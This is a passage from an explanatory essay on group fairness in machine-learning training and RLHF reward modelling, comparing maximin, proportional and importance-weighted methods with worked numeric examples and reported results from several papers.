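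Errors in the data can produce such a tail. Suppose that 2 percent of all recordings have wrong transcripts, which make +3 look like their best setting. Pooled training moves only from −0.80 to about −0.72. DRO with a radius of 81 balances accent A against the wrong transcripts and moves from 0 to +1. Accent A's risk rises to 4, and accent B benefits by accident. Classical robust statistics discards outliers, whereas DRO gives them more weight, and an attacker can easily make planted high-loss examples resemble a minority. Hashimoto and colleagues recognize this conflict and leave open whether any method can be fair to unknown groups and also resist bad data. They also advise against using their own method for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the people it protects may not be the groups known to suffer from discrimination.

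Labels would remove some of these problems, but someone would still have to decide which groups to label. Suppose half of the accent B speakers have their best setting at +0.5 and the other half at +1.5. If the trainer treats accent B as one group, maximin gives θ = 0.06. If she separates the halves, it gives θ = 0.25, and accent A's risk rises from 1.13 to 1.56, even though the speakers and recordings are the same. Pooled training gives the same answer however the data is grouped, which is an advantage of the sum over maximin.

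### A reward model for each group

In RLHF, the reward model combines annotators' conflicting preferences before the language model is trained. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons amounts to fitting the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. It also proves a lower bound on how far the resulting language model falls short, for a given group, of one tuned to that group's rewards alone. The bound is proportional to ε(1 − α_k), where ε measures how far the group's preferences differ from the others' and α_k is the group's share of the feedback, so the bound grows as that share shrinks.

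Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but they use a demanding benchmark: what each group could get from a model of its own. When groups want different things, any single language model will generally fall short of that, including the one they propose. The theorem shows that using one reward model leaves distinctive groups with a loss, but not that maximin is the right way to share that loss.

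Their method has two stages. The first learns several reward models without group labels, using expectation–maximization. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, refits each reward model on its own annotators' comparisons, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The second stage computes each group's reward under the current language model, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. It then checks again which group is worst off.

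The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model, and film reviews. A simulated majority supplied 80 percent of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, and a minority supplied the rest and preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews without favoring short ones, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences are compatible, so the experiment shows that training with a single reward model left unmet a preference it could have satisfied, but it provides little evidence about preferences that conflict.

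The larger experiment started from Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. Each of three datasets paired two groups of 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering sorted every user into the correct group by the fourth iteration. The baselines were single reward models trained on mixtures from 1:1 to 10:1. The table gives the results on the first dataset. Accuracy is the percentage of held-out comparisons that the reward model predicted correctly, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to the original Tulu2-7B's.

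| Training | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 | 57.8 | 44.0 |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 | 54.8 | 48.0 |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5 | 60.0 |

The accuracy figures are the stronger evidence for the critics. A ratio of 2:1 is enough to push the reward model's accuracy for the minority below chance, while the majority gains only 6 points. The win rates also support the critics, but they rest on 50 test prompts, so a single figure could easily be off by 7 points. On the other two datasets, the minority's win rate was 46.0 and 45.0 at 10:1, compared with 56.0 and 55.6 with MaxMin-RLHF. However, the MaxMin models appear to have learned from evenly mixed users, so the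 1:1 row is the fairest comparison. Compared with that row, the minority's win rate with MaxMin-RLHF is 8 points higher on the first dataset and 2 to 3 points higher on the others.

This leaves open how the method performs when the minority is also scarce in the data, the case that worries the critics most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. The minority's results steadily worsened, and MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of roughly 20 percent to bring the two groups near parity. This happens because a separate reward model learns only from its own group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of their number. With 10,000 comparisons and a 1 percent minority, that group's reward model has 100 to learn from. Maximin then optimizes only a badly estimated score.

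Their remedy, SharedRep-RLHF, splits each group's reward model into two parts. The first is a shared layer, fitted on everybody's comparisons, that extracts a few traits people may care about. The second is the group's own set of weights on those traits. If both groups like correct answers, for instance, the majority's data helps measure correctness for the minority too. The maximin stage stays the same.

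Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on film reviews, school mathematics and single-turn dialogue. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority's score gave positive sentiment a weight of 70 percent and brevity 30 percent. In the mathematics task, which used GSM8K problems, both groups gave correctness a weight of 20 percent. The majority gave the other 80 percent to brevity, and the minority gave it to step-by-step explanation in a Socratic style. The table shows the minority's average score on these two tasks. When the developers trained on the minority's true reward, that score reached 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics.

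| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

SharedRep-RLHF does better than plain MaxMin-RLHF in every review setting and in the three mathematics settings with the smallest minorities. MaxMin-RLHF does better on mathematics with a 15 or 20 percent minority, perhaps because a group with enough data of its own gains less from a shared layer that the majority's preferences also shape. But the mathematics scores do not change steadily with the minority's share. MaxMin-RLHF does better with a 1 percent minority than with 5 percent, and SharedRep-RLHF does slightly worse at 20 percent than at 1 percent, so differences between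 training runs may account for part of the pattern. The designers also built a shared preference into both tasks, and groups with nothing in common would gain nothing from the method.

Separate reward models may be worthwhile even without maximin. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* reports that, in a controlled setting, learning each preference mode separately raised overall accuracy from 46.9 to 67.9 percent and cut the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

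Choosing the worst-off group also requires comparing the groups' rewards, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model leaves all its predictions unchanged but can turn the worst-off group into the best-off one.

### Sharing out responses in proportion

Proportional methods avoid comparing rewards across groups. They let the model give different answers on different occasions, in proportion to how many people favor each. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) motivates the idea with two responses that divide evaluators almost evenly. If slightly more than half prefer the first, RLHF without a drift penalty always produces it, and people who prefer the second never get it. A tiny shift in opinion would make the model always produce the second instead.

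Kim and colleagues lay down four axioms for a rule that turns preferences into probabilities of producing each response:

1. Monotonicity: moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
2. Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the rule favors it too.
3. Population-proportional alignment: each response's probability is at least some positive fraction of the share of evaluators who rank it first.
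4. Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports cannot push its favorite's probability above a limit that rises with the group's size.

Random dictatorship satisfies all four. It picks one evaluator at random and follows that person's first choice, so each group's chance of deciding equals its share of the evaluators. Feffer and colleagues also discuss it as an alternative to averaging, but add that participants may dislike having a stranger decide for them. It is hard to apply in practice because preference datasets usually record pairwise comparisons, which do not reveal anyone's first choice.

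The method of Kim and colleagues gets around this with an upper bound. Let P(y ≻ y′) be the fraction of evaluators who prefer y to y′. Everyone whose first choice is y prefers it to every alternative, so their share cannot exceed y's worst result in a pairwise contest:

u(y) = min over y′ of P(y ≻ y′)

The rule then produces each response with probability u(y) divided by the sum of all the u values. Nobody has to label the evaluators.

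Suppose 60 percent of evaluators rank three responses a, b, c, another 30 percent rank them b, c, a, and the last 10 percent rank them c, b, a. Response a wins 60 percent in both its contests. Response b does worst against a, with 40 percent, and c does worst against b, with 10 percent. Dividing these lowest win rates by their sum, 1.1, gives the proportional rule's probabilities of 55, 36 and 9 percent, against true first-choice shares of 60, 30 and 10. RLHF without the penalty ranks responses by their average win rates, which are 60 percent for a, 65 for b and 25 for c, so it always produces b. The sum therefore selects a compromise that the majority ranks second over the majority's favorite. The proportional rule does not account for such compromises, because it considers only first choices.

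Pairwise data also limits how proportional any rule can be. If half the evaluators rank the responses a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every contest is a tie. The same is true if the halves rank them b, a, c and c, a, b. Half the evaluators put b first in the second population and none do in the first, but the pairwise data are identical, so the rule gives each response a third in both. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on such data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share in every population. For three responses that limit is two thirds, which is what each half gets in the tied example, where its favorite receives a third instead of a half.

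A proportional rule must sometimes produce unpopular responses, which lowers its approval. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can satisfy their third axiom and also always choose a response that beats every other by majority vote. They add a parameter β that moves the rule gradually from proportionality toward majority choice. On rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, RLHF beat a random choice of film in 78 percent of comparisons, but it gave some films that were people's first choice essentially no chance of being recommended. The proportional rule at β = 0 gave every film at least 49 percent of its proportional share and beat a random choice in 60 percent of comparisons.

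The results for language models are weaker. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with their method and with direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. On invented questions about favorite colors, the worst-represented color got none of its proportional share under the standard method and about 9 percent under the new one, while the win rate dropped from 86 to 62 percent. On a dataset about writing style, the same measure for the worst-represented group rose from 38 to 50 percent with almost no loss in win rate, and on one about expertise it rose only from 13 to 14 percent. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences for the style and expertise datasets and classified the trained models' answers, which adds noise to the measurement.

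This method recovers only how common each view is among the evaluators who made the comparisons. If 5 percent of evaluators hold a view that 30 percent of users hold, proportional treatment gives that view about 5 percent of the responses. A group's share of the data still sets its weight, and the rule changes only how much influence that weight gives the group.

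## The case that data shares measure evidence, not moral weight

On the third view of pooled training, the number of examples from a group determines how precisely a trainer can estimate that group's risk, and how much that risk should count is a separate choice. Opinion pollsters make the same distinction. They often interview more people in a small region than its population warrants, because a handful of interviews would give a poor estimate of opinion there. When they compute the national result, they scale those answers back down to the region's share of the voters.

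Someone who holds this view can agree with the critics that nine to one is a bad rate for trading one accent's errors against the other's. She can still use a weighted sum, because she can change the welfare weights without changing the recordings.

### Importance weighting

The tool for this is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a factor. Suppose the trainer has chosen a welfare weight λ_k for each group, with the weights adding up to one. The factor for an example from group k is then λ_k/α_k. Because α_k = n_k/n, the objective becomes

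(1/n) Σ_k (λ_k/α_k) Σ_{i in group k} ℓ(θ; z_i) = Σ_k λ_k · [(1/n_k) Σ_{i in group k} ℓ(θ; z_i)] = Σ_k λ_k R̂_k(θ)

Multiplying each example's loss by λ_k/α_k, where k is its group, cancels the data shares α_k. Averaged over the datasets the trainer might have drawn, a given model's weighted loss is Σ_k λ_k R_k, whatever the shares, as long as every group supplies some data. Rolf and colleagues use γ_k/α_k, with the population shares γ_k as the weights, so that a dataset with different group shares can represent the population.

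In the two-accent example, equal welfare weights give every accent B recording a factor of 5 and every accent A recording a factor of about 0.56. The best setting moves from −0.80 to 0, which is also what a trainer would get from equal numbers of recordings. In this toy case a single recording is as informative as a thousand. Real speakers differ, and a factor of 5 also magnifies the peculiarities of the few people who happened to be recorded. (A model flexible enough to fit every recording may hardly respond to the factors, which is a separate problem.)

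### What a lopsided sample costs

Take a fixed model, and let σ_k be the standard deviation of its loss across group k's examples. The average loss over n_k independent examples has variance σ_k²/n_k, so the estimate of the weighted risk has variance

V = Σ_k λ_k² σ_k² / n_k

With 900 recordings of accent A, 100 of accent B, equal welfare weights and equal noise, V is σ²(0.25/900 + 0.25/100) = σ²/360. With 500 of each, it is σ²/1,000. The unbalanced dataset therefore estimates the weighted risk only as precisely as 360 balanced recordings would. The table repeats the calculation for other datasets.

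| Recordings of accent A | Recordings of accent B | Equivalent number of balanced recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 900 | 100 | 360 |
| 9,900 | 100 | 396 |
| 900 | 200 | 655 |

With 900 recordings of accent A and 100 of accent B, adding 9,000 more of accent A raises the equivalent number of balanced recordings by only 36, while adding 100 more of accent B raises it by 295. If accent B stays at 100 recordings, no amount of accent A data can raise the equivalent number above 400.

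Training adds a further error, because the trainer picks whichever model looks best on the data in hand. Cousins and colleagues keep weights and sample sizes apart here too. The function that combines the groups' risks sets how to trade one group against another, and the sample sizes appear only in the bounds on the error. For a fixed model with losses between 0 and 1, the standard bound they use puts the measured risk within 0.14 of the true risk for 100 examples and within 0.05 for 900, with 95 percent confidence. They also warn of "overfitting to fairness", in which a model fits the quirks of a small group that the objective counts heavily. Their main result is that the majority's data reduces this danger in a shared model, because it rules out many of the models that could otherwise fit the small group by luck.

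### The best allocation

Now suppose that the trainer can afford n examples in total and decides how many to collect from each group. One more example from group k lowers V by about λ_k²σ_k²/n_k². At the best allocation this gain is the same for every group, since otherwise the trainer could do better by moving an example from one group to another. Taking the square root gives

n_k ∝ λ_k σ_k

Suppose the planner gives accent A a welfare weight of 0.75 and accent B a weight of 0.25, but the standard deviation of accent B's losses is three times as large, perhaps because its speakers use worse phones. Then λ_kσ_k is the same for both accents, and the best dataset is half and half. Accent B's data share is twice its welfare weight only because its losses vary more. Each accent B recording's loss is multiplied by 0.5, and each accent A recording's loss by 1.5. Anyone who inferred the planner's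 values from the data shares would wrongly conclude that she counts the accents equally.

Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that if the factors in a weighting scheme are not inversely proportional to the standard deviations of the groups' losses, another allocation, with factors that are, has the same expected objective and a smaller variance. The proof treats the model as fixed, so it covers measuring a risk but only part of learning a model.

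### A planner with limited data

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study the learning problem. A planner must use one linear model to predict an outcome, such as loan repayment, for two groups, red and blue. The American Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as commonly interpreted, rules out separate lending models for different groups. The relation between a person's characteristics and the outcome differs between the groups, so each has its own best coefficients, β_r and β_b. The planner chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 and wants the coefficients that minimize

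λR_r(β) + (1 − λ)R_b(β)

where the risks are expected squared errors. If 90 percent of the people are red, λ = 0.9 is a natural choice, but a planner who worries about the smaller group may choose 0.5. Fallah and colleagues separate this weight from the red group's share of the sample, which determines how much information the planner has about that group. In their words, a group "can therefore be oversampled without receiving greater normative weight".

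The excess risk from limited data is the amount by which the fitted model's weighted risk exceeds the lowest possible. Fallah and colleagues look for the method that keeps this excess smallest in the worst case, and which method does so depends on what the planner already knows.

A lender may have the application forms of everybody who applied but repayment records for only a few borrowers. It then knows how the characteristics are distributed in each group and has to learn only how they predict repayment. In this case, the cost comes entirely from noise in the outcomes. If the characteristics within each group are uncorrelated and equally spread, the best allocation is

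n_r/n_b = λσ_rρ_r / ((1 − λ)σ_bρ_b)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the characteristics cannot predict, and ρ measures how widely the characteristics vary. This is the rule n_k ∝ λ_kσ_k with one more factor. Fallah and colleagues compare it to Neyman allocation, a rule in survey sampling that divides interviews in proportion to each subgroup's population share times its standard deviation. In their simulation the best red share was about 0.71, against a predicted 0.73. More surprisingly, the cost does not rise as the two groups' best coefficients move further apart.

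That changes when the planner also has to learn the distribution of the characteristics from the sample. With a single characteristic, the best compromise is

β_λ = (λs_rβ_r + (1 − λ)s_bβ_b) / (λs_r + (1 − λ)s_b)

where s_r and s_b are the average squared values of the characteristic in each group. A planner who misjudges s_r or s_b puts the compromise in the wrong place between β_r and β_b, and the mistake is larger when the two are far apart. So the cost now has a variance term, which reflects noisy outcomes as before, and a bias term, which is roughly proportional to

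λ²(1 − λ)² (1/n_r + 1/n_b) (β_r − β_b)²

The sum 1/n_r + 1/n_b is smallest when n_r = n_b, whatever λ is. When the groups are very different, the planner should therefore sample them more evenly, even if the planner cares mostly about one of them. As a rough illustration, suppose there is one normally distributed characteristic with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise variance is 1 in both groups, and λ = 0.9. For large samples, the best data share for the red group falls as the gap between the coefficients grows, as follows.

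| Gap between β_r and β_b | Best data share for the red group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 10 | 55% |

The welfare weight is 0.9 in every row. In simulations by Fallah and colleagues, the share also moves from near λ toward one half. Their theory covers two groups and linear prediction, with an approximate extension to models such as logistic regression. Their experiments use only synthetic data. The bounds are exact only up to constant factors, so a developer could not derive a precise allocation from them.

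In a shared model, the group with less data does not necessarily bear more of the estimation error. With 50 red examples and 30 blue ones, estimation error raised both groups' risks by about the same amount when the characteristics varied equally in both groups. With 30 examples from each group, the blue group's risk rose more when its characteristics varied more widely. Data from either group improves the single set of coefficients that both depend on, so sampling one group more heavily does not simply favor that group.

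But estimation error can still redistribute risk between groups while barely changing the average. In the two-accent example with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, suppose an unlucky sample puts θ at −0.9 instead of −0.8. The weighted risk rises by only 0.01, from 0.36 to 0.37, but accent A's risk falls by 0.03 and accent B's rises by 0.37. Near the minimum, the effects on the two groups almost cancel in the weighted sum, although each may be large. Fallah and colleagues also find that fitted models tend to resemble those that a less extreme weight than the planner's would produce. A planner who has chosen λ therefore still has to check whom the sampling error hurts.

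### Measured errors and better allocations

Rolf and colleagues had tested the effect of allocation on real data in 2021, using models that are small by present standards. They describe a group's risk by

R_k ≈ a_k n_k^(−p) + b_k n^(−q) + δ_k

Here a_k n_k^(−p) is the part of the error that shrinks as the group's own examples increase, b_k n^(−q) is the part that shrinks as the total number of examples increases, and δ_k is the part that no amount of data removes. For example, in a linear model with shared coefficients and a separate intercept for each group, everyone's data helps estimate the coefficients, but only a group's own data helps estimate its intercept.

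If a_k is the same for all groups and p = 1, the allocation that minimizes the population risk makes each group's data share proportional to the square root of its population share. With two groups, one that has 10 percent of the people should supply 25 percent of the data. Its weight in the objective is still 10 percent. It gets extra examples because an additional example reduces error more for a group with little data. The square root appears because the total multiplies each group's own-data error by its weight, whereas the variance V contains the square of the weight.

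Rolf and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets, including skin-lesion images, book reviews and census records, each divided into two groups. They kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the mix of the two groups, with ten trials for each mix. The average loss hardly changed over a wide middle range of mixes, while the loss for each group could change considerably. On pictures of animals and vehicles, for instance, the average rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the training set. A developer can therefore often choose a mix that serves one group much better while raising the average loss only slightly.

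Reweighting helped less than collecting a better mix of data. It helped most when one group had a tiny share of the data, and the benefit shrank as the mix improved. It made little difference to the two random-forest models (collections of decision trees) and made the predictions for book reviews worse. This is roughly what we would expect from the 360-recording calculation, because reweighting can correct the objective but not add information.

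The importance of a group's own data also varied by task. According to the fitted curves, doubling a group's own pictures cut the reducible part of its error by about 30 percent, and the total number of pictures hardly mattered. For the book reviews, doubling a genre's own reviews cut its own-data term by 5 percent or less, and the total number mattered more. These curves are hard to estimate. In one experiment, the team used a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two genres to predict the best mix for a larger training set. On average, the predicted mixes gave a lower loss for the worse-served genre than equal or population-proportional sampling. But across ten pilots, the recommended share for one genre in a training set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82 percent.

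More data can also do harm. The skin-lesion images came from several medical studies, and one of these supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving that study out raised the model's AUROC on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for ranking every malignant lesion above every benign one. So the number of examples is only a crude measure of evidence.

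### Valuing groups and sampling them

In *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022) assign a price to each example and a value to each group's performance. A learning curve for each group predicts how well the model will perform for that group, given the number of examples from every group. The developer then looks for the allocation within budget that has the highest weighted sum of predicted group performances.

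Their introductory example is an invented model that detects deforestation in four countries. An image from one country also improves performance in the others, but by less, and images from the third country cost twice as much. The four countries are valued equally, so each has a quarter of the welfare weight, but the best allocation is 500 images each from the first and fourth and none from the second or third. Average performance is 21.4, compared with 18.8 when every country supplies 200 images. Relative to equal sampling, the second country's performance rises from 16.7 to 17.3, while the third's falls from 19.5 to 17.3.

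The more detailed example is about polygenic scores, which estimate a person's risk of a disease from many genetic variants. About 78 percent of the participants in the studies that supply the data have European ancestry and 2 percent have African ancestry. Cai and colleagues simulated the genomes of 200,000 people of each ancestry, 5 percent of whom get a disease. Treating a person costs 5 units and is worth 100 if the person would otherwise fall ill, so treatment is worthwhile when the predicted risk is above 5 percent. They measure a score's performance by the average net value per person of following this rule. The developer can collect data from 5,000 pairs of one patient and one healthy person, with at least 500 pairs from each ancestry.

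Increasing the number of pairs from 500 to 5,000 raised performance from 1.69 to 2.31 for African ancestry and from 0.16 to 0.45 for European ancestry. Cai and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the groups: by their shares of the American population, equally, and at 1.5 for African ancestry against 1 for European. Their method adds 100 pairs at a time from whichever group is expected to give the largest weighted gain.

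With population shares as the welfare weights, this method collected more African-ancestry data than a dataset that mirrors the population, and it performed better overall. Equal weights moved the sample further toward African ancestry. The weight of 1.5 made little further difference, because by then a small gain for that group required a large loss for the other. Always sampling the worse-served group, which aims at equal performance, put all the additional data into European ancestry, where it eventually brought almost no improvement.

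The example shows that setting data shares equal to welfare weights can be wasteful even for somebody who accepts those weights. It is not evidence about real polygenic scores, which often perform worse for people of African ancestry. Cai and colleagues chose simulation settings that favor that group. They also trained a separate score for each ancestry, so no single model had to fit both groups, and the valuations affected only which data to collect. They report the population-mirroring dataset as 3,300 and 700 pairs, which add up to 4,000 rather than 5,000, so the size of its disadvantage is uncertain.

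### When nobody sets the weights

In all these studies, someone first chooses λ, but in ordinary pooled training nobody does. Rolf and colleagues show that a trainer who multiplies group k's losses by w_k in effect targets a mixture in which group k's share is proportional to w_kα_k. If every w_k is 1, that mixture is the dataset itself, even if the trainer regards the recordings only as evidence. The evidence view explains how a trainer can, and perhaps should, treat data shares, but it does not change what unweighted ERM minimizes.

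Cai and colleagues suggest a way to audit such choices. An auditor decides how much she values each group, then compares the performance of the developer's allocation with the best performance the same budget could have achieved. They take a large gap as a sign that the developer's implied preferences differ from the auditor's. But the gap is weak evidence of what the developer wanted, because a developer who misjudged the learning curves or copied population shares out of habit would leave the same gap as one who cared less about a group.

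A defender of the evidence view can answer that the default is harmless when the groups agree. If both accents had the same best setting, every choice of λ would lead to it, and the unweighted average would estimate it most precisely. Weighting the accents equally would then reduce 1,000 recordings to the equivalent of 360, with no benefit to either group. This is a good reason not to reweight automatically, but a trainer can't verify that the groups agree without comparing them. Agreement is harder to defend as an assumption for preference data, where people also dispute whether annotators supply evidence about a common answer or have a say in what the answer should be.

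Importance weighting also requires group labels. Operators without them, like those Hashimoto and colleagues describe, cannot compute λ_k/α_k even if they have chosen λ.

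## Whether low loss on preference data means high average welfare

Importance weighting lets a trainer choose how much each group's loss counts, but the choice matters only if loss tracks something people care about. On preference data, the link between loss and welfare is loose. The logistic loss on a comparison measures how well two scores predict somebody's choice. The person who chose never sees the scores. She is affected by the response that the language model later produces, and how much she minds getting one response instead of another depends on her utilities. Pooled fitting still maximizes a weighted utilitarian sum of minus the loss, but the welfare in that sum is the accuracy of predictions about people's choices. (Loss and satisfaction can come apart in ordinary text prediction too. In an autocomplete test by Hashimoto and colleagues, users valued slang completions more than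 the loss on them would suggest.)

### Strong preferences and the logistic curve

Take two responses, A and B, and let d_i be the amount by which person i prefers A, which is negative if she prefers B. Under the Bradley–Terry model she chooses A with probability σ(d_i). With plenty of data, the fraction of comparisons that A wins approaches the average of these probabilities,

p = Σ_i w_i σ(d_i)

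where w_i is person i's share of the comparisons. The reward model has one number to fit, the gap g between the two scores, and its average loss is

−p ln σ(g) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this expression is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p, which means

g = ln(p/(1 − p))

The fitted gap is therefore the log-odds of the average choice probability, while the average utility gap is Σ_i w_i d_i. The two are equal if everyone has the same d, because taking log-odds undoes σ. If d varies between people, the two can differ, because σ compresses strong preferences before averaging and taking log-odds of the average doesn't undo that compression.

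Suppose that 60 percent of people prefer A by 2 units and 40 percent prefer B by 4. The larger group chooses A with probability 0.881, and the smaller group with probability 0.018. The pooled probability is 0.6 · 0.881 + 0.4 · 0.018 = 0.536, so the fitted score gap is about 0.14 in favor of A. The average utility gap is 0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 4 = −0.4, so B is better on average. Using −0.4 as the score gap would raise the loss from 0.691 to 0.727. Here, minimizing the loss moves the scores away from average utility, and more data would not help.

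A group's influence on the scores is its size times the distance of its choice probability from one half. That distance is 0.381 for people who prefer A by 2 units and 0.482 for people who prefer B by 4, so doubling the strength of a preference increases each person's influence by only 27 percent. Because the distance can never exceed 0.5, the reward model would still rank A first even if the 40 percent preferred B by a million units. A stronger preference for B could change the ranking only if the majority preferred A by less than ln 5, or about 1.6 units.

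The problem nearly disappears when preferences are weak compared with the noise in people's choices, because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero. If the two groups preferred their favorites by 0.2 and 0.4 units, the pooled probability of A would be 0.490 and the fitted gap −0.038, close to the true average of −0.04. If people's utility gaps are spread symmetrically around the average, the ranking of two responses is correct however wide the spread, because most choices go to the response with the higher average utility. The ranking goes wrong only when a minority cares much more than the majority.

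*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical case with this skew. A company trains an assistant that helps students with college admissions, and most of its customers have high incomes. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most would rather see something else and gain slightly when the assistant stops mentioning the grant, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

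A better fitting method cannot solve this problem if each person answers once and anonymously. If everybody preferred A by 0.14 units, people would also choose A in 53.6 percent of comparisons. The data would be the same as in the divided population, but A really would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. Asking people the same question twice would help, at least if they answered afresh each time. Each person would repeat their answer about 86 percent of the time in the divided population, compared with about 50 percent in the uniform one.

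### Ranking by average win rate

With more than two responses, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give each response any score, and comparisons that cover all pairs equally often. At the lowest loss, the number of wins that the scores predict for each response matches the number it actually had:

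Σ_b σ(s_a − s_b) = Σ_b p(a, b)

Here s_a is the score of response a, p(a, b) is the fraction of people who choose a over b, and b runs over the other responses. Adding one half to each side, as if each response also competed with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function for every response, evaluated at that response's score. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher average win rate.

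Average win rates and average utilities can rank responses differently even when the majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large types of people and three responses, X, Y and Z. The last column shows each response's average win rate when all pairs are compared equally often.

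| Response | Utility, first type | Utility, second type | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 51.1% |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45.2% |

Y has the highest average utility and narrowly wins a majority of its comparisons with both X and Z. But X has a higher win rate because it beats Z in 57 percent of comparisons, while Y beats Z in 52 percent. Y's average utility advantage over Z is twice as large as X's, but it combines a large gain for one type with a substantial loss for the other, and the logistic curve compresses the gain more than the loss.

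The ranking also depends on which responses the developer chose to compare and how often each appears in the data, not only on people's shares of the data. Shirali and colleagues show that if X and Y are equally common in the dataset, raising the share of Z from 2 to 4 percent switches the winner from Y to X, even though nobody's preferences have changed and Z is not a serious candidate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also express a response's Borda count as its average percentile across people, where each person's percentile for it is the fraction of all responses that she likes less. This limits how much any one person's feelings can count. In their synthetic test, each response is a number a between 0 and 1. Responses below 0.8 have utility a for everybody. Responses of 0.8 or more have utility 2a in half of the cases and 0 in the other half, so their average utility is still a. The best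 response by average utility is 1, but responses just below 0.8 win about 90 percent of their comparisons, and responses above 0.8 win about half. The fitted scores followed the win rates closely and departed from average utility.

Their positive theorem gives conditions under which Borda count and average utility rank responses the same way. A person's deviation for a response is her utility for it minus the average utility for it. The rankings match if the deviations are independent across responses, have the same distribution for every response, and meet a mild technical condition that normal and uniform distributions satisfy. In other words, people may disagree, but they must disagree about as much over one response as over any other. Differences of taste in phrasing might come close to meeting these conditions. The Pell Grant case does not, because information about aid matters greatly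 to some students, while most other content matters a little to everyone.

One could also prefer Borda count to average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A small group with strong enough feelings about the answers other people get could determine everyone's answers under average utility, but not under Borda count. Someone who shares this concern can accept the theorem and deny that it describes a defect, but must then defend pooled fitting as a voting rule and give up the claim that it maximizes average utility.

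To detect such disagreement, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. They trained such models on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion applied. The responses explained 53 percent of the variation in utility on the combined data, compared with 89 percent on the helpfulness half and 77 percent on the harmlessness half. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1 percent of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers), compared with 3.7 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness half. Ranking responses by a low percentile of the predicted distribution cut this rate from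 32.1 to 13.4 percent for one variant of the distributional model, with no change in its accuracy on helpfulness. These results are evidence from real data that pooling hides disagreement, but the disagreement is between two criteria for judging answers, and the annotators may have agreed on both.

### Average reward as the target of training

Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains without a separate reward model, has the same problem. How often the trained model produces a response, divided by how often the starting model does, serves as the response's score. With enough data, this score ranks responses by Borda count.

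Their target is the average reward across user types, weighted by how common each type is. Each type's rewards have no fixed zero, so they defend this target by proving that the only rule for combining the rewards that gives the same ranking wherever the zeros lie is a weighted sum plus a constant. This rules out maximin, and therefore the objective of MaxMin-RLHF. The argument depends on what comparisons can measure, so a critic who has another way to compare the groups' welfare need not accept it.

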